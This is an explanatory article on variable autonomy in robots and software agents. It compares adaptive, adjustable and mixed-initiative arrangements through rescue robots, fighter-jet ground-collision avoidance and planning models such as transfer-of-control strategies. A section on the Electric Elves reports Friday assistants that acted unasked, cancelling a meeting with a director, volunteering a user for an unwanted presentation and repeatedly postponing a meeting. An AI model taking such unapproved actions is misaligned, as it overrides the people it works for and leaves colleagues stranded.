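# Adaptive, adjustable and mixed-initiative autonomy: who holds control when a person supervises an artificial agent

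## Control, and the authority to change who has it

A robot or software agent has variable autonomy if it can do more or less of a job on its own while the job is under way. Its supervisor may operate it by hand for a few minutes, let it continue alone, and later take the work back. Engineers have tried such agents in search and rescue, nuclear decommissioning, driving and office scheduling. They disagree about who should have the right to change the division of work. Under adaptive autonomy only the agent has that right, under adjustable autonomy only the human supervisor has it, and under mixed initiative both do.

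A single robot can illustrate all three arrangements. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) studies a mobile robot doing the sort of work that rescue teams need in damaged buildings. The operator sits at a laptop that shows a map, the robot's status and the video from its camera. The operator can steer the robot with a joypad, which engineers call teleoperation, or click on a point on the screen and have the robot plan a route and drive there by itself.

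Manual control and autonomous navigation are useful in different situations. After the 2011 tsunami, workers in hazmat suits at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant steered robots by remote control for many hours, with only brief training. The robots had some autonomous functions, but according to Chiou and colleagues the industry did not trust them enough to use them. An operator who has to describe the scene to teammates can hardly steer well at the same time, so it helps if the robot can navigate by itself. When the robot's sensors become unreliable, steering by joypad may be better.

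### Who is driving, and who may change that

While steering with the joypad, the operator chooses each movement. After the click, the navigation software chooses the path and the speed. Control is the power to choose the action that the robot is carrying out at a given moment. It always applies to a particular choice. For example, after the click the software controls the steering, although the operator picked the destination. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang and Arkin's survey of human-robot teams, what a party controls can range from low-level motion to the goals of the mission. For the robot on the laptop screen, control here means control of the steering.

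Switching authority is the right to change who has control, or how much the agent may do alone. It is separate from control itself, so a supervisor can have it all day without ever steering. Suppose a robot is driving itself and the operator can take over at any time. The robot has control, and the operator has the authority to end it. If the operator is steering and the software may cut in when it detects trouble, the operator has control, but the software can take it without the operator's agreement. In *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*, Small, Lee and Mann (2018) treat the use of this authority as a "meta-control task" on top of the driving, which a human, a machine or both can perform. The task takes extra effort because whoever performs it has to notice that conditions have changed and decide what to do.

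As Hardin and Goodrich (2009) define them in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, the three arrangements differ only in who controls the agent's level of autonomy. Adaptive autonomy gives the agent exclusive control of the level, and adjustable autonomy gives the supervisor exclusive control. In mixed initiative, the two "collaborate to maintain the best perceived level of autonomy". Hardin and Goodrich simulated robots searching a wilderness for missing people, and described each robot's role by how much responsibility it held and how much authority it had to change that responsibility. Under mixed initiative in this simulation, the robots could change level by themselves, and the supervisor could also change it.

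### When the robot stops making progress

Suppose the robot comes to a halt on its way to a known destination. An attentive operator sees this on the video. The software needs a measure of it, and Chiou and colleagues supplied one by running a second route planner on a clean map, free of unexpected obstacles. That planner continually reports how fast the robot ought to be moving towards its destination. The error at time *t* is the gap between this ideal speed and the robot's actual speed:

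$$e_t = s_E - s_R$$

A brief dip in speed should not count for much, so the software keeps a running average in which old readings gradually fade:

$$E_t = \alpha \, e_t + (1-\alpha)\,E_{t-1}$$

The first version of the system changed the driver whenever *E* rose above 0.07 metres per second, with α set to 0.06. Chiou and colleagues chose these values by replaying earlier trials and finding the settings that best reproduced when human operators had switched. A stalled robot has an error of 0.1 metres per second. If the average starts at zero, it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ) after *n* readings and passes the threshold at the twentieth.

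An agent's trigger is the condition that causes it to start a transfer of control, here a stall that lasts. In a pilot experiment, a simple threshold switched control too often. Its replacement grades the error as small, medium or large, and does not switch control while the robot is reversing, on the assumption that whoever is driving is already trying to recover.

Under adaptive autonomy, only the software can switch control in response to the stall. If the operator was steering and had stopped to answer a teammate, the navigation software takes over. If the navigation software was driving and met rubble that its map did not show, the operator gets control back, whether or not they are ready. The operator can neither refuse the change nor make it happen sooner. Chiou and colleagues did not build this version, but removing the operator's switch from their system would produce it.

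With adjustable autonomy, the level of autonomy doesn't change until the operator changes it, however long the robot stalls. Chiou and colleagues call this "human-initiative" control. In their earlier trials, some operators drifted back to the mode they preferred, and some switched in response to a drop in performance. Others switched in anticipation of a drop, taking up the joypad when the sensor readings grew noisy. Some systems of this kind suggest a change of level, but the operator keeps the authority to switch and may ignore or miss the suggestion.

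In a mixed-initiative system, either the operator or the software can change who has control. If the operator is busy and the robot stands still, the software takes over the steering. The operator can take it back immediately, and the software can switch again once enough error has built up. When the two keep undoing each other's changes, they are in a conflict for control, which Chiou and colleagues encountered in their experiment with a physical robot.

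A person can also trigger a change of control without having authority over it. In Hardin and Goodrich's simulation, searchers under adaptive autonomy began a close search of an area as soon as the supervisor clicked to confirm that an object found there belonged to the missing person. The supervisor could not order a close search or call one off, so the authority still lay with the searchers. Hardin and Goodrich list other triggers from earlier work, including a change in the operator's workload, bodily signs of stress, and a robot's own diagnosis that it is not making progress. None of these triggers determines who has the authority, since either a person or a program could watch for the same lack of progress, for example.

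Small and colleagues describe a system that fits the three definitions less neatly. A manager or operator divides the job into steps beforehand and assigns a level of autonomy to each. When the robot completes a step, the software moves it to the level planned for the next one. It seems most natural to read this as adjustable autonomy, because a human made every decision about switching in advance and the software only carries those decisions out. If the robot stalled partway through a step, the plan as written would not change its level of autonomy, since the step would be unfinished. Small and colleagues accept this loss of flexibility so that operators know when the robot will need them and when they can take a break, and they suggest automatic replanning when something goes wrong.

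### Levels of autonomy

The robot on the laptop screen has two levels of autonomy, joypad and click. Many systems have more, and these are usually counted using scales that derive from the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts alone. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review of farm robots, explains two of the levels in between. At level 4 the robot proposes an alternative, and the human can accept it or choose something else. At level 6 the robot gives the human a limited time to veto its decision before carrying it out.

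At level 4, a stalled robot would propose a detour and wait for the operator to respond, however long that took. At level 6, it would start the detour once the time to object ran out, so an operator who was looking elsewhere would lose the choice by not responding.

The scale still influences how organisations judge how advanced an artificial agent is, according to *Human control of AI systems*. Its weakness is that it uses one number to describe several different kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later divided the work into four functions, which *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* lists as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each function can have its own level of automation.

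The click-to-drive robot shows why this helps. Its sensors gather the information, and its software works out where the robot is, though a human may still have to judge from the video whether a shape in the dust is a casualty. The human selects the destination, the software selects the route, and the driving is fully automatic. An average level of autonomy across these functions would not describe any of them accurately. Even so, according to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, researchers who define robot autonomy precisely have mostly used a single scale of human involvement.

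In *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Hussein and Abbass (2018) use "automation" for what a machine is able to do and "autonomy" for what people allow it to do. In this sense, the Fukushima robots had a fair amount of automation and almost no autonomy. Hussein and Abbass argue that giving a machine more autonomy than its abilities justify leads people to rely on it beyond its limits, and giving it too little wastes what it can do.

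A level of autonomy defines how much the agent does alone, not who may change the level. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, for example, describes household robots that people direct with their eyes and with electrical signals from the brain. At the lowest level, the user navigates step by step. At the next, the user picks a landmark and the robot goes there. At the highest, the user only indicates a food or drink and the robot does the rest. Any of the three arrangements for switching authority could be used with these levels.

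### Taking turns and blending

In the examples so far, the human and the robot have taken turns steering, which is called traded control. In blended control, both contribute to a single movement. For example, if the operator pushes the joypad to the left and the software computes a straighter course, the wheels follow a combination of the two. In a milder form, the operator steers and the software intervenes only to prevent a collision.

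In the 1970s, researchers on undersea manipulators distinguished sharing a task with a computer from trading it. The choice between the two is still disputed in driving, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents it as a debate about the pitfalls of automation.

Blending makes it harder to say who is driving, because neither party alone chose the resulting movement, but it need not make it harder to say who has the authority to switch. Chiou and colleagues count shared control, their name for blending, as one more level of autonomy. The level doesn't change while the inputs mix, and in most such systems the operator can't set the proportions. They suggest that their own robot could have blending as a third level, which the software would select when the error was only medium and the operator needed some help. The robot would then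 enter and leave blended control by switching levels.

Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2025), in *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, use "shared control" more broadly, for any system in which a human and a robot work on a task together, even if the human only gives high-level directions. Clicking on a destination could count as shared control under that definition, but Chiou and colleagues classify it simply as autonomy. Chiou and Stolkin co-wrote both papers.

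### The same words for different arrangements

The names of the three arrangements are also used inconsistently, especially "adjustable autonomy". Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, use it for an agent that varies its own autonomy by transferring decisions to other parties. Their example is an office system at the University of Southern California in which each researcher had a software assistant called Friday. Friday decided when to ask its user about matters such as attending a meeting on time, and when to act without asking. Under Hardin and Goodrich's definitions, this is adaptive autonomy.

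Some of Friday's users wanted a guarantee that certain decisions would come to them, so Scerri and colleagues added constraints that let a user forbid or require particular actions. These constraints limited the agent's authority to transfer control, but within them the agent still decided when to do so. Small and colleagues use "adjustable autonomy" differently again, as a general name for systems whose level of autonomy can change and, elsewhere in the same paper, for those that depend on the human operator to change it.

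Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, avoid "adjustable" and contrast "adaptive" with "adaptable". The human changes the level of automation in an adaptable system, and the system changes it in an adaptive one. Hussein and Abbass follow this practice. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted drivers, gives the human-factors meaning of its title as automation that changes level on preset criteria, for instance by handing control back to a person who has stopped paying attention or relieving one who is overloaded. *Test Agents* (2018), on software testing, uses "adaptive autonomy" in the same way, for agents that decide when to change their own level. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the American scientific advisory body, covers both adaptive and adaptable approaches with the term "flexible autonomy".

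Jiang and Arkin trace the term "mixed initiative" to 1970, when Carbonell applied it to a program that taught students through dialogue, and they date its first use for human-robot teams to 1997. They call a team mixed-initiative only if the human and the robot may each step in and take control from the other. They complain that many systems called mixed-initiative let the human take control from the robot but never the reverse. By their definition, the laptop robot with only an operator's switch is not mixed-initiative, however often the human and the software take turns driving.

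*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) uses a far more permissive definition. It covers software for exploring data through charts, and its definition requires that human and agent both make decisions and act towards a shared task. In 20 of the 36 systems it examined, the agent offers a few options. A program that offers options and then waits does not take control from anyone, so Jiang and Arkin would not call it mixed-initiative.

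| Term | Where it has this meaning | Who may change the level | Name by Hardin and Goodrich's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable autonomy | Scerri and colleagues | The agent, within limits set by the user | Adaptive autonomy |
| Adjustable autonomy, as a general name | Small and colleagues | Human, agent or both | Any of the three |
| Adaptable autonomy | Hussein and Abbass | The human | Adjustable autonomy |
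| Human-initiative control | Chiou and colleagues | The human | Adjustable autonomy |
| AI-initiative or sliding autonomy | Contreras and colleagues | The agent | Adaptive autonomy |
| Flexible autonomy | National Academies | Human or agent, depending on the system | Adaptive or adjustable autonomy |
| Mixed initiative, strict sense | Jiang and Arkin | Both, and each may seize control | Mixed initiative |
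| Mixed initiative, loose sense | *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* | Left open | Possibly none of the three |

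## The case for letting the agent decide when control passes

If only the supervisor can transfer control, they may be unable to do so when it matters. A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn, an office worker may not see a message for an hour, and an operator with several urgent tasks may not notice that another has gone wrong. Adaptive autonomy lets the agent transfer control without the person doing anything.

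Managing the switching is also extra work, even for someone who is present and alert, and it often comes when the task is hardest. Andes and Rouse (1992) argue in *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems* that there is little ambiguity if person and machine tell each other explicitly what they are doing and what they intend, but that the effort of communicating can exceed the benefit of the machine's help. They would have the machine make the switch when users are unlikely to notice the need for it or to be able to act on it.

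### Pulling up without the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop it for the F-16, whose pilots have often flown undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98 per cent of them. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, describes the causes in *Auto GCAS*. Hard manoeuvres can leave pilots unconscious or disoriented, and the pace of combat can overload them or fix all their attention on a target.

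LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, divide the system's operation into four phases. The software predicts the aircraft's possible paths and detects when the aircraft is heading for the ground. It warns the pilot, then takes over and climbs away, and it ends the manoeuvre once the aircraft is clear. The system must do all of this without relying on the pilot to act, because the pilot's condition may have caused the emergency.

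The software must take over early enough to avoid the ground, but not so early that it interferes with pilots who are flying low on purpose, who may then switch it off. LeClair and colleagues give the design three rules: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The software therefore waits as long as it can, and in a fighter that can pull up hard, it can wait until the aircraft is closer to the ground. A needless takeover counts as a nuisance if the pilot can safely let it run, but one that creates a risk of collision breaks the first rule. LeClair and colleagues accept that no such system can rule out harmful takeovers, and weigh that risk against the deaths the system would prevent.

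AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations have an interest in the system, but some of the individual cases are hard to dispute. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada, about six months apart, and so could not have used a cockpit switch to hand over control. In the first case the pilot was alone in the aircraft, and the software took over at about 2,600 feet.

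A warning would not have helped them either. Many civil aircraft carry terrain warning systems, which alert pilots but leave the recovery to them. LeClair and colleagues report that pilots of small aircraft still fly into the ground at an unacceptable rate, and that operators often ignore or disable equipment that gives too many false alarms. They also report that Auto GCAS significantly reduced these crashes in military fighters, where manual systems had not reduced them enough. AFRL's system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and the U.S. Air Force (2026) describes continuing upgrades on the F-16 in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*. Test pilots flew an experimental civil version for 61.3 hours and avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but they also found critical deficiencies in its software.

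The pilot keeps some authority. Defence Blog mentions an override on the fighter system, and LeClair and colleagues require a manual disconnect on the civil one, so the complete system is strictly mixed-initiative. But the software alone decides to start the recovery, and an unconscious pilot cannot use an override. The rescues are therefore good evidence for letting an agent take control unasked, though not for stopping a conscious pilot from taking it back.

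Auto GCAS also has an unusually easy decision to make. It guards against one hazard, which it can predict from the aircraft's motion and a terrain database, and the right response is nearly always to climb. Most agents have to work out whether the person needs help and what kind.

### Adaptive aiding

*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) traces the idea of automation that varies with the operator's needs to a 1976 proposal by William Rouse. Rouse later recalled that the first pilots to hear of it, in 1974 and 1975, responded with anything from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found pilots positive, though still conservative.

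Rouse was reacting against a common design approach in which engineers computerise everything they can and leave the rest to the human. According to Andes and Rouse, most aids designed this way never reached service, and operators often did not use the ones that did. An adaptive aid changes how much it helps as the task and the operator's needs change. It can make a task easier (by simplifying a display, for example), do part of it, or do all of it. The person gives up control of the task entirely only when the aid does all of it.

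Rouse's framework allows the designer, the user or the aid to do the adapting. He favoured one arrangement in which the aid can take tasks away from a busy user but leaves it to the user to take them back, so that the two do not pass a task back and forth like a "hot potato". Parasuraman and colleagues found that most designers of the time were more cautious and wanted the pilot to consent to each change of level. In the Pilot's Associate, an American programme to build an intelligent assistant for the cockpit, the machine was to act without consent only if doing nothing would have immediate and dire consequences, which is also when Auto GCAS acts.

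The framework left many decisions to designers. Andes and Rouse gave a fighter mission of 42 events to three designers working alone and to a pair made up of a designer and a former pilot. For each event, they had to specify what help the aid should give and what should trigger it. One participant chose no help for 5 per cent of the events, and another for 43 per cent.

A current design keeps much of this. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept for supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. The system gathers and interprets the sensor data, then ranks the possible actions. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, and tells the operator afterwards. Before an action that could escalate a confrontation, it waits until the operator approves or a visible countdown runs out, and the operator can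 veto the action during the countdown. People can lock critical tasks into this second mode before the mission.

Two naval experts tried earlier versions that used a single level of automation, and preferred different levels in different situations. Two more experts then assessed the mixed version. Van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge they have not fully evaluated it, and list confusion about who is in control among its drawbacks. Although people choose the modes in advance, the countdown still gives the agent some authority when the operator does not respond.

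### What sets off a transfer

A countdown measures only time. Designers have tried many other triggers, and each responds to something different.

The simplest trigger is an event in the task, which Parasuraman and colleagues call critical-event logic. If an enemy missile comes within a set range, the aircraft starts its own defences. The US Navy's AEGIS combat system works similarly: a ship's commander sets a small number of rules before the fighting starts, and in the fully automated mode the defences operate without anyone pressing a button. Because such a trigger doesn't depend on how the person is coping, it can take work from a pilot who was managing well and do nothing for one who is struggling with a problem the rules don't cover. The rules can also interact in ways nobody foresaw, so designers keep them few enough for the planner to understand.

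A second kind of trigger is based on performance, such as the robot stalling in Chiou and colleagues' experiments or a pilot starting to miss targets. But a drop in performance may come too late. In a 1985 experiment that Andes and Rouse recount, people took longer to spot targets about 20 seconds before they began to miss any, which would have given an aid time to step in. Not all overload shows up this way. Parasuraman and colleagues note that pilots can keep their performance very high for a while through sheer effort, perhaps at the expense of less critical tasks. A trigger that monitors only the main task will then detect no problem until they tire.

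Workload measures are meant to detect that hidden effort. A common method gives the operator a small extra task and treats poor results on it as a sign of little spare capacity. The measure has to track changes from minute to minute and identify which kind of work is causing the strain. A pilot with too much to look at may still have no trouble with spoken messages, so a system that detects only overload may take away the wrong task.

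Bodily signals such as heart rate, pupil size and the electrical activity of the brain are useful because they continue even when a supervisor thinks hard for several minutes without touching a control. To use them, engineers need a profile of each pilot that links the signals to states such as fatigue or overload. If the profile is wrong, the agent will take control unnecessarily or fail to take it when it should. In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues considered such measures costly and unproven in the cockpit.

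Other systems predict what the operator is likely to be doing and compare that with the operator's actual behaviour. If the two don't match, the system monitors the operator more closely or changes the aid. This works best when there is only one sensible way to do the task. When operators have a lot of freedom, the predictions are wrong more often, and then some tasks are done by both the person and the machine while others are not done at all.

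In all these cases the trigger causes the agent to take work from the person. The agent usually gives work back when it is uncertain. Scerri and colleagues describe earlier systems that passed a decision to the user whenever uncertainty was high, and others that did so when a mistake could cause serious harm. But an agent that has learned a wrong rule may register no uncertainty and so not ask, and when an agent does ask, the user may be absent. Both problems occurred in the office system that Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe built.

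### How the Electric Elves failed

The Friday assistants were part of a system called the Electric Elves. Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for a presentation and order lunch. It tracked the user with GPS and other sensors, but often could not determine where the user was or what the user intended. The user had better information but didn't want constant interruptions.

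At first, Friday learned from its user's past choices by building two decision trees (sets of branching rules). One determined what to do, and the other determined whether to do it without asking. When the second tree's output was to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. Scerri and colleagues added a time limit, so that Friday would act by itself if it had no answer after five minutes.

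That led to what they call "dramatic failures". Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied its learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

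### Planning the transfers in advance

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should not choose only once between acting and asking. Earlier methods, including Eric Horvitz's rule for making that choice, had generally assumed that a person would answer promptly. The Electric Elves needed a plan for when nobody answered, one that accounted for the harm to the rest of the team.

They call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. It is a sequence of actions, worked out beforehand, that either pass the decision to a person or an agent or change the arrangements with the rest of the team. The agent goes through the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision.

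In their notation, H gives the decision to the human and A gives it to the agent. H(5)A, the rule that caused the trouble, gives the human five minutes to answer, after which the agent decides. H alone means the agent waits indefinitely for the human. The countdown on the naval boats also has the form H(*t*)A, where *t* is the time allowed for a veto.

The letter D stands for a coordination change, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes, which inconveniences other people but allows more time for a decision. Under HDHA, for example, Friday asks the user, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, gives the user more time, and finally decides for itself.

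To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each, meaning the average result weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose the decision comes at time *t*. Its value is the expected quality of the decision, *EQ(t)*, minus the cost of having kept everybody waiting, *W(t)*. If *P(t)* is the probability density of a response at time *t*, the expected utility of a strategy is

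$$EU = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,\bigl[EQ(t)-W(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

Quality and response times depend on who has control, so the calculation has a separate part for each stage of the strategy. If the human has until time *T* and the agent then decides at once, the result is

$$EU_{H(T)A} = \int_0^T P(t)\,\bigl[EQ_H(t)-W(t)\bigr]\,dt \;+\; \bigl[EQ_A(T)-W(T)\bigr]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

The first part covers cases where the human answers in time. The second covers cases where the human doesn't, and the agent decides for itself after the team has waited until *T*.

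A coordination change sets the clock back. If the agent makes it at time Δ, gains *v* minutes and pays a cost *c*, the total cost of a decision at a later time *t* is

$$W(\Delta) + \bigl[W(t-v)-W(\Delta-v)\bigr] + c$$

The team cannot recover the time it has already lost, but from then on the cost of waiting grows as it did *v* minutes earlier.

### A worked example

In an invented example, Friday has to decide whether to start a meeting without its user. The user's decision would be worth 10 and Friday's own 6. The user's response time is exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, so the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long Friday has already waited. Keeping the team waiting for *t* minutes subtracts 0.02*t*² from the value of the decision.

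If Friday acts at once, it gets 6. If it waits indefinitely, it always gets the better decision eventually, but some waits are very long. The average of *t*² for this distribution is 2 × 10² = 200, so the expected penalty for waiting is 0.02 × 200 = 4. The expected result is therefore 10 − 4 = 6, the same as acting without asking.

Suppose that Friday asks and waits for up to 10 minutes. The user answers in time with probability 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.632. These cases contribute 6.32 in decision quality minus 0.32 for waiting, or 6.00. In the other 36.8 per cent of cases, Friday makes the decision itself, which is worth 6 minus 2 for the wait. These cases add 0.368 × 4, or about 1.47, for a total of about 7.47.

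To find the best time to stop waiting, suppose that *T* minutes have passed without an answer. In the next minute there is roughly a one-in-ten chance of an answer, which would be worth 4 more than Friday's own decision. Waiting therefore brings an expected gain of 0.4 a minute. The waiting cost is rising at 0.04*T* a minute, the derivative of 0.02*T*². Friday should go on waiting while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal:

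$$0.4 = 0.04\,T \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 10$$

Working out the integrals gives the same answer. The formula for H(*T*)A reduces to

$$EU(T) = 6 + 0.4\,T e^{-T/10}$$

and its derivative, 0.4e^(−*T*/10)(1 − *T*/10), is positive before 10 minutes and negative afterwards.

| Strategy in the invented example | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| A (act at once) | 6.00 |
| H(5)A | 7.21 |
| H(10)A | 7.47 |
| H(20)A | 7.08 |
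| H (wait indefinitely) | 6.00 |

The five-minute limit does fairly well here, but the best limit depends on how much Friday's decision is worth and how quickly the user tends to reply. If Friday's decision were worth only 1, as it might be for a meeting with the director, an answer from the user would be worth 9 more, and Friday should wait 22.5 minutes. If the decision were worth 6, as before, but the user took an hour on average to reply, Friday should take over after 1 minute and 40 seconds.

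Whether Friday should take the decision back also depends on how the waiting cost grows. If it grew by a flat 0.3 each minute, the expected gain of 0.4 from waiting another minute would always be larger, and Friday should never take the decision back. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the chance of a response stays constant and the waiting cost does not accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over control should leave it with the user indefinitely.

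Finally, suppose that after 10 minutes Friday can postpone the meeting by 10 minutes, for a penalty of 1. If it decides by itself instead, it gets 6 − 2 = 4. If it postpones, the waiting penalty starts again from the beginning, and Friday can expect 7.47, minus the 2 already lost and the 1 for postponing, or about 4.47, so postponing is better. But after another 10 minutes without an answer, postponing would be better again by the same calculation, and so on without end. In an office each delay annoys people more than the last, so the Electric Elves system gave later delays larger penalties and ruled out a fourth.

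### Choosing a strategy as things change

Real users moved around, and their response times changed as they did. They took about five minutes on average to answer a message on an office computer and about an hour on a handheld device. A strategy that was right when the user was in the office could be wrong ten minutes later if the user had since left.

Scerri and colleagues handled this with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for making a series of choices under uncertainty. It consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. For Friday, a state included who had control, whether the user had answered, the time relative to the meeting, where the user was and how often the meeting had already moved. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce that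 the user was or wasn't coming. As in the model above, the rewards included a gain for a good decision and losses for waiting and postponing. They also included a loss for interrupting the user.

An algorithm called value iteration then finds the best action in every state. It starts with a rough value for each state and repeatedly improves it, using each action's immediate reward and the value of the states it leads to, until the values settle. The result is a policy, a table with one action for each of the 2,800 states of a meeting. Friday looks up its current state and takes the action listed there. If the user leaves the office, the state changes, and Friday may follow a different strategy from there.

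The best choice did vary with the situation. With estimated figures for a small meeting and a user in the office, asking first and then acting scored 41.9, against 14.8 for acting at once and −277 for waiting indefinitely. When the meeting was large and the user was only a listener and away from the department, asking first was no better than acting at once. Friday asked most often when the penalty for postponing was moderate. When the penalty was small, mistakes mattered little and Friday could decide alone, and when it was very large, Friday could safely rule out postponing without asking.

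Ten people used the Electric Elves between June and December 2000. Their assistants, called Fridays, ran day and night and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without being told to. Group members sent each other very few emails about delays. The Fridays repeated none of the earlier version's serious failures, and their remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

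A small research group that included the system's designers ran this trial, without a comparison group. The trial shows that planned transfers avoided failures that a fixed time limit had caused in the same office with some of the same users, but not that the users would have done worse if they had made every transfer themselves.

A fixed rule was enough for one of Friday's jobs. Each week an automated auction chose who would present at the research meeting, and Friday had to decide when to stop waiting for bids or for the group leader's choice. Conditions hardly changed from week to week, so a rule written in three lines of code closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the full decision process.

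### Limits set by the user

One objection is that an agent that decides when to hand over control is hard to predict. Few users could read a table of 2,800 entries and work out what Friday would do in a given situation. Scerri and colleagues addressed this by letting users set constraints on both states and actions. Some users ruled out moving meetings to lunchtime. Others made Friday ask them instead of acting alone in situations where they knew they would always answer.

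Friday treated these constraints as absolute and searched for the best policy that satisfied them. It also ruled out any state in which every action was forbidden, along with any earlier action that might lead there. Scerri and colleagues proved that any policy passing this check will never break a prohibition. The users' constraints, ten in all, together removed 1,180 of 2,760 states from consideration.

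The proof assumes that the model is right about what can follow from each action, so it doesn't cover an event the designers left out or a GPS device that gives the wrong location. Users also have to anticipate each danger and describe it in terms Friday can recognise. Someone who has never had a meeting with the director cancelled may not think to forbid Friday from cancelling one.

Constraints also don't ensure that the user will answer. If a user requires Friday to ask and forbids it to act alone, but then doesn't respond, the original problem returns and the team is left waiting in the meeting room. Loosening the constraint would solve this, but only by returning the decision to the agent.

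Friday could choose among many strategies even with all ten constraints in place, and no user set that many. Within those limits, its choices depended on the designers' estimates of how much harm a delay does and how quickly people reply. The policy was stable around the values they had chosen, but elsewhere a slightly different estimate could change it sharply. The calculation also treated each decision separately, although a user with five questions waiting is less likely to answer any of them promptly.

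Some users dealt with the uncertainty by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

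## The case for leaving the decision to the person

Users of the Friday assistants came to meetings early because they could not tell when the assistants would act without them. Adjustable autonomy removes that doubt because the agent cannot start making decisions alone until its supervisor lets it.

Defenders of leaving the decision to the person also argue that a supervisor who makes every change to the agent's autonomy keeps practising the judgement this requires. They add that anyone who later wants to know why the agent was working alone can ask the supervisor.

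### Surprise, practice and having someone to ask

An operator surprised by a change of control has to work out what happened before doing anything useful. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) compared forced and voluntary handoffs with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators did a computer exercise that combined four tasks, while software managed the automation based on estimates of their workload. In two of the four sessions the automation took over a task by itself, and in the other two it needed the aviator's consent.

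The aviators kept a much better understanding of the situation during voluntary handoffs. They also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking a task it was already doing. This is good evidence for asking first. But the software tracked workload in every session, so the experiment does not show that the aviators would have noticed for themselves when they needed help.

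People may also like predictability even when it doesn't improve their performance. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, studied software interfaces that change to suit the user. People were more satisfied when the changes were more predictable or more accurate. Greater accuracy also improved their performance and led them to use the adaptive features more. An occasional surprise may therefore be acceptable from an agent that is usually right, at least when a wrong guess means only a moment's search for a button.

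One argument for leaving the decision to the person is that it keeps them in practice. Vogl and colleagues note that pilots who rely heavily on automation may lose flying skill through lack of use. Deciding when to hand over a task is also a skill, and under adaptive autonomy the supervisor seldom exercises it. If the agent meets a situation its designers did not provide for, the supervisor has to make a kind of decision they may not have made for months.

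The third claim comes from ordinary management. Miller writes in *Delegation Architectures* that a supervisor who delegates work remains responsible for the outcome and keeps the authority to match. It would be odd to ask an operator to justify a switch in control that they could neither make nor prevent.

Defenders can also point out how much an adaptive agent has to infer. A pilot's heart rate may rise from overload, excitement or a cramped leg, and a conscious pilot often knows which without any sensors. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, argues that detecting a change in someone's condition does not establish what the change means, what will follow from it, or whether automation should intervene. Vogl wants to improve adaptive automation by requiring separate evidence for each of these steps, and does not conclude that the person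 should decide.

### Calling a play

Supervisors who make every change themselves need a quick way to do it. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman base their method on how people delegate to each other. Parasuraman had earlier co-written the 1992 review of adaptive automation in aircraft. In this later work, he and Miller argue that automation that the human adjusts can improve awareness and performance and keep workload balanced, and that delegation avoids many of the problems of adaptive systems.

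Their model is a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players, who have all learned it, work out the details on the field. The coach can also add instructions when the details matter.

Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator picks a type of mission, such as "Airfield Denial". The software already has a model of this mission, in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and may also have to suppress air defences. The operator must still supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, but can then press "Finish Plan" and leave everything else to the planner, including the choice of aircraft.

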